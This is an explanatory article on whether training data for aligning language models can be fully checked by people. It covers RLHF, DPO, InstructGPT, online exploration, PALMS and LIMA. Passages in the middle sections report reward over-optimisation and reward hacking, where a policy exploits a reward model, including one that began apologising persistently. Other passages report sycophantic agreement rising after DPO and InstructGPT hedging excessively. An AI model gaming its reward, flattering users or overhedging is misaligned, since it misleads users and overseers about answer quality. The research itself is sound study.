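# Fully Hand-Checked Feedback Data for Aligning Language Models

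## What it means for people to check every training example

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers first pre-train it on a vast collection of existing text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it tends to reproduce whatever the collection contained, including abuse and falsehoods, and it does not reliably do what a user asks. So developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples that show how it should answer. For many of these examples, a person compared two answers to the same question and picked the better one.

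Feedback datasets are small enough, compared with pre-training text, that people could conceivably check every example. Whether they could do so in practice depends on what counts as an example, which differs considerably between the main training methods.

### From one prompt to a trained model

For example, a prompt might be "How do I get red wine out of a wool sweater?", with two possible answers. Answer A is to blot the stain, rinse it with cold water and dab on a little wool detergent. Answer B is to wash the sweater in hot water, which will probably shrink it.

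The simplest option is to train the model to reproduce answer A, without using answer B. A prompt with one answer to imitate is a demonstration, and training on demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

A preference pair keeps both answers and adds a label marking A as better. The annotator who supplies the label may be a crowdworker, a contractor, a domain expert or one of the researchers. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that such labels work well partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But the label is relative, so a person who checks a preference pair vouches for the comparison and not necessarily for either answer. If both answers had recommended a hot wash, the annotator could still have preferred the one with the gentler detergent, and the model would still have trained on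 that pair.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference pairs in two stages. First, developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, so that the answers annotators preferred score higher. Then the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model the policy in this second stage because they treat it as a rule for producing answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) still describes RLHF as the dominant way to correct problems left by pre-training.

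The scores get their meaning from the Bradley–Terry model of preference. It supposes that each answer has a hidden strength, a positive number, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, as Lambert does, a line of algebra gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. Then r_B − r_A is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers answer A, the cold-water advice, is 73%. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same result, since the prediction depends only on the gap between them. A high reward therefore means that an annotator would probably prefer the answer to a lower-scoring one, not that the answer is good.

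To fit the reward model, developers adjust its scores to make the labels people gave as probable as possible, which they do by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability. Each label pushes on the gap between the two scores with a force equal to one minus the probability the model had assigned to that label. In the example, a label for A pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.27. If the annotator clicks on B by mistake, the push is 0.73 in the opposite direction, nearly three times as strong. The pushes cancel out when 73% of the labels on pairs like this one favour A. Occasional mistakes therefore leave a narrower gap between the scores of good and bad answers than careful labels would have produced.

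Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Its loss function, built on the same formula, makes A more likely relative to B. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang et al., 2025) attributes the recent shift towards such methods to the computational inefficiency of reinforcement learning.

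So far a person has always picked answer A. With AI feedback, another language model picks it. Developers show the model the prompt and both answers, often with a written principle to judge by, and record its choice as the label. According to Lambert, the earliest documented large-scale case is Constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, in which people wrote the principles and a model applied them. The formula, the training procedure and the data format can all stay the same, so a pair labelled by a model looks like one labelled by a contractor unless somebody recorded the difference.

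### Three senses of "fully hand-checked"

In its loosest sense, "fully hand-checked" can mean hand-labelled, which is to say that a person gave every label. In the wool sweater example, an annotator read both answers and chose A. This rules out labels from a machine judge, but it doesn't prevent errors by an annotator who was tired, misread the question or clicked the wrong box.

A stricter claim is that the dataset is double-checked, meaning that a second person reviewed every label. This should catch many careless mistakes, but even careful people often disagree, so the reviewers also need a way to handle disagreements.

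The most demanding claim is about the texts rather than the labels. A training process is fully read if a person has read or written every text the model trains on. SFT on hand-written demonstrations meets this standard with almost no extra work, because the author of each answer has seen it. DPO on hand-labelled pairs does too, since an annotator has to read both answers to compare them. RLHF does not meet it automatically, because the reinforcement learning stage generates new answers during training and the model trains on those too.

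These senses do not rank neatly from loosest to strictest. Two people could review every label in a preference set, and the developer could then use that set to build a reward model that scores hundreds of thousands of answers nobody reads. Conversely, one researcher could write and read every word of a small set of demonstrations that no colleague looks at.

### Where the senses come apart: InstructGPT

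The clearest example is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, chose them partly by a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. This was close supervision by the field's standards. The sizes below are for the training data only.

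| Training material | Amount | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 prompts | Contractors wrote the answers |
| Rankings for the reward model | 33,207 prompts, with 4 to 9 answers each | Contractors ranked the answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 prompts, about 256,000 generated answers | None; the reward model scored the answers |
| Pre-training text mixed into reinforcement learning | About 2 million excerpts | None; a random draw from GPT-3's training data |

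People labelled the demonstrations and rankings by hand, but some training examples were derived automatically from that work. Contractors wrote some instructions together with several worked question-and-answer examples, and the researchers automatically recombined these pieces into multiple training examples. People wrote all of the text, but nobody needed to read each assembled example. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,207 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus ties, which the researchers dropped. Each pair reflects a contractor's judgement, but most were inferred from a ranking rather than decided separately.

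Ouyang and colleagues report that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each because of cost. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Researchers on an earlier summarisation project agreed at a similar rate, 73 ± 4%, so carelessness among the contractors does not seem to explain the disagreement. These are raw percentages, not corrected for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa is.

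If every pair were equally hard and contractors chose independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that each contractor picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time, leaving roughly one label in six on the minority side. This is only a rough estimate, because real pairs vary in difficulty and some minority labels reflect different tastes rather than errors. Still, it suggests that a second reviewer would have found many labels worth discussing.

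InstructGPT's training data was the furthest from being fully read by people. In the last stage, the policy produced about 256,000 answers, roughly eight for each of the 31,144 prompts, and only the reward model scored them. That reward model was a decent but limited substitute for a person. In a cross-validation experiment, reward models correctly predicted 72.4 ± 0.4% of the choices made by contractors whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6 ± 0.9% of those made by other contractors. Contractors did rank some answers from reinforcement-trained policies, but most of the comparisons involved answers from the SFT models. The last stage also used pre-training text, which nobody read, to stop the model from getting worse at standard language tasks.

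There was a good reason to include the unread reinforcement learning stage. Contractors preferred models that had gone through it to models trained only on demonstrations, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. In 2022, someone who insisted that people read every training example would have had to give up the stage that produced the best results or find another way to use the rankings.

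Checking a label, in any sense, requires a stated standard, and in this project the standard changed. When the contractors labelled the training data, their instructions were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, the researchers reversed that order. A reviewer who applied the evaluation rules to the training data would therefore have marked some labels as errors even though they followed the original instructions.

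### Why check everything, and why most developers do not

One attraction of hand-checked data is that developers know where the labels came from, which can help them explain a model's faults. InstructGPT, for example, hedged too much, sometimes answering a simple question by saying that there was no single answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions were partly to blame, because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. They could form that suspicion because they knew who had made the labels and under what rules. Outsiders can do very little of this with current commercial models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data and synthetic data, some of it from unreleased Anthropic models, but doesn't give separate amounts for the two or identify who or what supplied the preferences.

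Accountability is a related but vaguer benefit. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT followed the preferences of its contractors, the researchers who instructed them and, through the choice of prompts, OpenAI's customers. They also acknowledged that this group does not represent everyone the model affects. Critics therefore know whose judgments to dispute, though this does little to settle whether the labels were right.

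The more practical worry is that a model will pick up faults from machine-made labels. This could happen with Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs. For 125,000 of them, a rule marked the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than the answer from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B. A GPT model judged another 125,000, and the remaining 10,000 were multi-turn conversations. *Olmo 3* (2025) justifies the rule on the grounds that the contrast between the two answers matters more than the quality of either. That is often reasonable, but if the large model had recommended the hot wash and the tiny one cold water, the rule would have marked the hot wash as better.

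*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter version's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with what the user says) more than doubled after the DPO stage, and the later reinforcement learning did not remove the increase. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to less sycophantic agreement than training on the rule-labelled pairs alone. This seems like good evidence that the source of the labels matters, but weaker evidence for human labels in particular, since Lambert attributes sycophancy partly to biases in human annotators.

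Simply mixing a small number of human comparisons into a large volume of AI feedback does not in general correct the AI judge's biases and may even reinforce them, according to *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026). The paper instead proposes a version of DPO that corrects for systematic differences between the judge's preferences and people's. If such corrections prove reliable, they would weaken part of the case for labelling everything by hand.

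Human labels also contain mistakes. Yeh and colleagues re-examined part of a well-known human preference dataset from Anthropic. In one conversation, the user agreed that board games were a good idea for a date, then asked for other activities. The annotator chose an answer that kept discussing board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. In other cases both answers were harmful or wrong, and annotators had no way to reject both, so they chose more or less arbitrarily. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. The best argument for using people is that noise, unlike bias, tends to average out as a dataset grows, though this argument is weaker for very small datasets.

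The argument for using AI feedback instead is mostly about money and speed. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs at least a dollar and sometimes more than ten, while a label from a capable model costs less than a cent. This price gap began to matter only with GPT-4 and its successors, because models of the GPT-3.5 generation were too unreliable to supervise others. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of the course accompanying the book that AI feedback became the default after some early debate.

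Lambert thinks machine-written demonstrations have largely replaced human-written ones, because strong models now write better answers than most people can supply at scale. For preference pairs, academic experiments often find AI feedback about as good as human feedback, though some find it works best to send the hard cases to people and the rest to a model. Leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and NVIDIA combines human and AI feedback in several of its open models. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of each the latest commercial systems use. As of 2026, Lambert could find no open model whose developers had released all of its human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

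Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 suggests how far current practice is from having people read every training example. Crowdworkers still help with preference selection. But to learn how the model had behaved during reinforcement learning, the company used another Claude model to summarise roughly 1.5 million training episodes from the final phase alone, and staff reviewed the summaries along with underlying transcripts. Various Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, around one in 4,000, and a person then examined the claims that seemed notable.

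## Training on labelled pairs directly or through a reward model

A developer with a set of preference pairs can train the policy on them directly with DPO or use them to train a reward model first, and this choice determines whether all the feedback can be checked by hand. DPO needs only the pairs that people have judged, whereas a reward model is used to score answers nobody has read. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes it as a way to avoid asking people about every answer the policy writes.

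### What the DPO loss does

For a prompt with a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss as

loss = −log σ( β log[π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B) / π_ref(B)] )

Here π(A) is the probability that the policy responds to the prompt with answer A, word for word. π_ref(A) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training, usually the SFT model. The ratio of the two measures how much training has raised or lowered the chance of answer A. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley–Terry formula again. It turns the difference between the two terms into a predicted probability that an annotator prefers A, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that prediction is close to 1. The smaller the constant β is, the further the policy has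 to move from the reference model to represent a preference of a given strength.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the cold-water answer from the wool sweater example and halves that of the hot-wash answer. With β at 0.1, the difference is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the predicted probability rises only to 53%. To reach 73%, the odds of the cold-water answer over the hot-wash answer would have to grow by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000. For a hundred-word answer, a shift of about 10% per word is enough to produce that growth, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words.

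The formula comes from the existing goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward r while staying close to the reference model. The best policy for that goal is known to be π(A) = π_ref(A) × exp(r(A)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Rearranging gives r(A) = β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] + β log Z. Z is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every answer the model could write, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in r(A) − r(B). Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss, in which the policy in effect serves as its own reward model.

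As when training a separate reward model, a label affects training most when the model had predicted the opposite. Some variants of the loss reduce this weighting because such labels may be mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without the weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

DPO's loss refers only to answers in the dataset, so people can check everything it trains on, but a policy can also minimise the loss by writing answers nobody has labelled. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt with three possible answers. Annotators compare only the first two, and each gets one label in its favour. The loss is then at its lowest whenever those two answers are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the probability satisfies this, and so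 does a policy that always writes the third answer. In a toy experiment with a single preference, DPO and two similar methods moved substantial probability onto unlabelled sequences. Checking all the training data by hand therefore doesn't ensure that people have seen anything like the trained model's outputs.

### How a policy comes to exploit a reward model

In RLHF, annotators take part only at the start, when they supply the labels for training the reward model. The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer that produces a single number. The policy then generates answers and trains on the reward model's scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, often for thousands of steps.

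Training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not people would agree with the score. Suppose the policy could write 1,000 equally good answers to a prompt, and the reward model's scores for them are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of half a point. The highest-scoring answer will be overrated by about 1.6 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model would predict that annotators prefer it to a correctly scored answer 83% of the time, although they would actually prefer it only 50% of the time. Training would keep making that answer more likely although it is no better than the others. Searching through more answers tends to turn up larger errors, so a reward model that looks accurate on a random sample can still be badly wrong about the answers the policy ends up writing.

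Researchers call the result over-optimisation. The score keeps rising while quality, as people would judge it, levels off and then falls. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy began to apologise persistently, and training collapsed.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether fresh labels fix overoptimisation. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for the human annotators. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the larger model labelled the answers, and the researchers retrained the reward model and then the policy.

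In the first round, the policy improved and then collapsed. Its average score from the simulated annotator fell below zero once its KL divergence from the starting point, the usual measure of how far a model's probabilities have moved, reached about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large distances. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained with every method the researchers tried. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was safest, because policies that had already deteriorated were hard to recover.

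These models are tiny and no person labelled anything for the experiment, so the 200-nat threshold probably means little for other systems. The general pattern seems more robust, since *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports it across training methods and model sizes. However, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows mathematically that some errors in the reward help training, and that a policy can stall around mediocre answers for a very long time.

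The problem remains without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and the two similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. When they put little restraint on drift, most of the largest models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. A DPO model's accuracy at ranking the answers in labelled pairs had little or no relation to the quality of its own summaries.

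He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, saw something similar with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of 170,000 human comparisons. As the DPO policy moved away from its starting point, it ranked held-out human pairs more and more accurately, but its win rate against the SFT model peaked and then declined. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that a lower DPO loss isn't theoretically guaranteed to bring a higher reward. A team that uses DPO therefore can't rely on the fit to its labels to decide when to stop training. It needs a person, or at least a machine judge it has reason to trust, to compare newly written answers during training.

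### Efficient Exploration at Scale

A reward model may be worth its risks if it lets the language model learn more from each label. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured this effect in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had gone through pre-training and SFT but not RLHF. They drew 202,000 prompts on writing, coding, mathematics, science and other topics from an internal collection, using 200,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation. A simulated annotator chose between two answers to each prompt used to collect feedback, and the labels arrived in batches of 64.

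They compared four algorithms, which differ mainly in where the answers the annotator sees come from. "Offline" here means that all the labelled answers come from the starting model, and "online" means that they come from the policy as it changes.

| Algorithm | Source of the answers to label | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting model throughout | Fits one reward model to all the labels, then trains the policy |
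| Periodic RLHF | The latest policy, renewed every 400 batches (25,600 labels) | Starts both models afresh each time, using all labels so far |
| Online RLHF | The current policy | Adjusts both models after every batch |
| Information-directed exploration | The current policy, with pairs chosen for uncertainty | As online RLHF, and also updates an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty |

All four change the policy in a similar way. The reward model estimates p, the probability that the annotator would choose a given answer over the other one in the pair. Training then raises or lowers the log-probability of that answer with a weight of p − 1/2, while a penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its recent versions. Each pair is used twice, once in each order. If p is 0.73 for the cold-water answer, its weight is +0.23 and the weight for the hot-wash answer is −0.23.

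Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then deteriorate sharply. Asghari and colleagues avoided this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every push in their online algorithms. A nudge of 0.01 would change the two pushes to +0.24 and −0.22. They would no longer cancel out, so training would slightly favour the answers the policy has just written as a whole. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate also dealt with the deterioration, but reduced performance.

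Information-directed exploration also chooses which pairs of answers to have labelled. Its reward model includes an ensemble of 100 small predictors, each with different random starting values, which together add less than 5% to the number of parameters. The policy writes sixteen answers to a prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every predictor estimates the probability that the annotator would prefer one answer to the other, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair whose estimates have the highest variance. When a prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water, the highest-variance pair was "positive" against "Neutral". The two answers in the lowest-variance pair gave the same verdict in slightly different words, so a label on that pair would have given the model almost no new information.

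With fewer than 20,000 labels, this algorithm matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The paper also projects a 1,000-fold reduction in the labels needed once the algorithm has one million, but this projection is extrapolated from fitted curves and assumes that the offline curve keeps its shape out to a billion labels, 5,000 times the number of training prompts.

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a reward model. They found the results uncompetitive with their online RLHF, although the best results were somewhat better than those from offline RLHF.

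The main limitation of these experiments is that a simulated annotator, not people, supplied all the labels. The annotator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It made each choice at random with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so the noise in its labels has exactly the form that the smaller reward model assumes. The labels don't reflect annotators' tiredness or disagreements between people who want different things.

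The win rates came from the same simulator. A policy that had learned to exploit the simulator's errors would have scored well, so the win rates don't measure how much people would have liked the answers. Some of the saving would probably remain with real annotators, but it is unclear whether it would still be tenfold. According to the paper, earlier work on choosing informative examples reported two- to fivefold gains on narrower sets of prompts.

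### How much of that training a person would have checked

Even if people replaced the simulator, they would judge only a minority of the pairs the policy trains on. Each step of the online algorithm begins with 64 prompts, and the annotator judges one pair of answers for each. The policy trains on that pair and on a second pair, the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen answers to the same prompt, which the annotator usually hasn't compared. The step then adds 64 new prompts without labels, and the reward model picks two pairs of answers for each. The policy trains on every pair in both orders.

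| Pairs used in one step | Ordered pairs | Shown to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 64 labelled prompts, the pair in the question | 128 | Yes |
| 64 labelled prompts, highest against lowest score | 128 | No, except by coincidence |
| 64 new prompts, two pairs each | 256 | No |
| Total | 512 | 128 (25%) |

At this rate, 20,000 labels correspond to about 160,000 ordered pairs, and the annotator has seen 40,000 of them. The proportion is presumably about the same for information-directed exploration, since it is trained in a similar way, according to the paper.

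Even a quarter overstates the annotator's direct influence, because the annotator's choice adjusts the reward model, and the reward model's new estimate then determines how the policy is updated. If an annotator clicked on the hot wash by mistake and the reward model still put the cold-water answer at 70%, the policy would move towards cold water. That may well be better than following the label, because the estimate also draws on all the other labels. But checking the label doesn't check what the policy learned from the pair.

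People could judge every pair in this scheme, which would take 256 labels per step instead of 64. The steps that now use 20,000 labels would then need 80,000, still well below 200,000. However, it is far from clear that the efficiency would carry over, because a single click is a much noisier signal than an estimated probability. Training would also have to wait for the annotators more than 300 times.

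### Fixed labels and a changing policy

Some of the benefit of online collection comes from labelling answers that the policy would currently write, which doesn't require a reward model. Labels become less useful as the policy changes, even though they remain correct. Once the model has stopped recommending hot washes, it can learn little more from the wool sweater pair. It might now have to choose between two cold-water answers, one of which recommends a detergent that damages wool, and the dataset may contain nothing about that.

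Google DeepMind's *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found a clear advantage for online methods that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain alone. Policies trained offline were good at telling better answers from worse ones but less good at writing answers. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) notes that policies trained on a fixed dataset often do poorly on unfamiliar inputs. But collecting new comparisons does not guarantee progress. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that some online methods can keep collecting uninformative comparisons for an exponentially long time.

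"Online" in this literature often means that a reward model labels the new answers, as in iterative DPO. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) finds that iterative DPO consistently beats ordinary DPO, but the procedure begins by fitting a separate preference model to the original human labels. To keep its data fully checked, a project would have people label the new answers instead. The current policy would generate a batch of answers, annotators would judge all of them, and the developers would run DPO and repeat the process. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest keeping the old labels alongside the new ones and restarting from the SFT model each time, although they tested this only with reward models.

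Changing the loss may also get more out of old labels. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *HUMANLINE*, found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times higher after online training than after offline training. They closed the gap on the same offline data by regularly replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and limiting how much any single token (a word or piece of a word) could contribute to the loss. They don't claim that this works on every dataset. The reference model needs to have been fairly likely to write the answers, which favours labelling the model's own answers over borrowing a dataset.

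### Whether full checking is worth the lost efficiency

One reason to accept the loss is that it may be small when people label a dataset once and don't add to it. In He and colleagues' experiments on HH-RLHF, DPO's answers beat the SFT model's 84.3% of the time, compared with 80.9% to 84.6% for four reinforcement learning methods that used a reward model. GPT-5.2 judged the answers, but the preference labels were human. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), which also used human labels, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did best on two benchmarks when trained with DPO, and on another when trained with a reward model and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The tenfold saving in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* is over offline RLHF, not over DPO on carefully checked pairs.

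Faults are also easier to trace with DPO than with a reward model. If a model trained with DPO starts apologising too much, its developers can search a finite set of pairs for apologies and see how annotators judged them. With a reward model, they would have to search the labels and also work out how it had scored a great many answers that no one had read.

However, human labels are often the scarcest resource, and training on answers no one has read does seem to reduce the number needed. He and colleagues propose Ultra-DPO, which trains on human pairs with the ordinary DPO loss and adds a small term for newly written answers, scored by the policy's own implicit reward. With half of the human labels, it did better than every competing method did with all of them. The human pairs seem to keep the policy in line with human preferences. As the policies drifted further from the SFT model, those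 trained only on machine-scored answers eventually disagreed with held-out human labels more often than they agreed, while Ultra-DPO stayed above 55% agreement.

A more basic objection is that reading every training example may be less useful than reading what the trained model writes. The model's output matters most in the end, and DPO leaves much of it undetermined. If a reward model really could save nine labels in ten, annotators could spend that time reading the trained model's answers, which would probably reveal more about its behaviour than the extra labels would.

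The strength of this objection depends on whether the saving holds up with real annotators and against a better alternative than offline RLHF. The most useful test would compare information-directed exploration with hand-labelled rounds of DPO, giving each the same number of human labels and having people judge the results. Until someone runs it, we don't know how much efficiency a team gives up by keeping its data fully checked. It could be anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of ten or more.

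## How few examples can change a model's behaviour

A small set of demonstrations is often enough to change a model's behaviour, which makes checking every example by hand much more practical. Researchers have changed models' tone, format and stated values with between 80 and a few thousand examples. There is less evidence for small sets of preference pairs, and most of it comes from machine-generated labels.

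### Eighty answers to sensitive questions

The original GPT-3 models were only pre-trained, and they might answer a sensitive question with a rant or a piece of fiction. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) describes an attempt to change this with a training set small enough to read in an afternoon.

The two OpenAI researchers chose eight sensitive subjects and wrote down a position on each. On health, for example, the model should not diagnose illnesses or prescribe treatments. They then compiled 80 questions, each with an answer of 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions were on broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and ten targeted subjects the model had handled badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. A professional writer wrote the answers. The researchers supplied outlines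 for the ten targeted questions, and checked and edited the answers to the other seventy. The dataset therefore comes close to being "fully hand-checked" in every sense of the term.

They compared the resulting models with the untouched ones and with control models fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, which were well written but took no particular position. Each model answered 40 new questions three times. Three raters, who didn't know which model had written an answer, scored how well it matched the written position, from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters:

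| Subject | Untouched GPT-3 | After training on the 80 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Political opinion and destabilisation | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The mean of the eight ratings rose from 2.9 to 3.9, although the model barely improved on terrorism. Good writing alone seems to account for some of the change, since the control models scored between the untouched models and those trained on the 80 answers on an automated measure of toxicity. The largest model's scores on 18 tests of arithmetic, language and general knowledge all stayed within three percentage points of their earlier values.

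The effect grew with model size across eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest model was the most toxic before training and the least toxic afterward. Solaiman and Dennison suggested that still larger models would need fewer examples. They also noted that 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training set, so the model had not simply memorized 80 replies.

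To decide how many examples to write, they had fine-tuned the largest model on growing numbers of their own questions and answers. The results mostly levelled off at around 60 examples, but they measured only punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question at all. The figure of 60 is therefore an estimate of how many examples it takes to teach a format, and is probably a poor guide to how many it takes to teach values.

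A model with an average rating of 3.9 can still give bad answers. One test question came from a child whose teacher was touching them and had told them to keep it secret. The original model replied that it was not for the child to question the teacher. The trained model called the teacher's behaviour grooming and suggested telling another adult or the police, but it also told the child to be grateful for the opportunity to make a choice.

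### A thousand demonstrations

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tested whether a similar approach could produce a general-purpose assistant. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens, and used no preference data. They wrote 200 of the demonstrations themselves, took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and picked 150 stories by hand from a Reddit writing forum. The other 600 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and from wikiHow, where they relied on votes, moderation and automatic filters to find good answers. People had written these texts, but the procedure didn't require anyone on the team to read all of them, so the dataset, though known for its careful curation, may not have been fully hand-checked.

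Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of five other models. LIMA's answer was at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, Anthropic's Claude's in 46%, Google's Bard's in 58%, and in 65% for DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples. It was very good for a model trained on 1,000 examples, but it didn't match the best assistants of its day.

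In smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples made no difference to answer quality, as graded by ChatGPT. Filtering the examples for quality and style added about half a point on a six-point scale. Training on varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than training on wikiHow articles, which all answer "how to" questions.

Zhou and colleagues explained these results with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style or format to use with users. If this is right, a small dataset should be enough, because a model can learn a style from few examples.

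Their experiment with conversations fits the hypothesis well. The 1,000 examples included no dialogues, and LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns in live conversations. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, ten they wrote themselves and twenty they adapted from Stack Exchange comments. The retrained model failed on one of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues probably could not have taught a model to converse from scratch.

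### Where the claim about style held and where it failed

Most of the evidence for LIMA came from judging which of two open-ended answers was better, and such judgements can give too much weight to style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of new maths problems right, and the maths copy got 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems using LIMA's judging instructions, it chose the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time. Zhou and colleagues used human judges for their main results, but GPT-4 agreed with those judges about as often as they agreed with one another.

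The same study also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Errors of format had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Errors of reasoning kept falling up to the full training set, which for maths contained 7,500 problems. Accuracy roughly followed a power law,

accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

where D is the number of examples and b is a constant that depends on the model and task. Under this law, every doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor. If b were 5, the factor would be about 1.15, so a model at 40% would reach 46% after one doubling and 53% after two. A team that wants better reasoning therefore has no obvious place to stop labelling, whereas a team that only wants a consistent format can stop quite early.

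Later work has mostly supported this division. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, discussed below, defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by retraining only its output layer, and finds that this is not enough for maths. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) supports the view that much of the gap between a pre-trained model and an assistant comes down to a small set of stylistic words, but finds that reasoning ability may be less superficial than earlier studies suggested.

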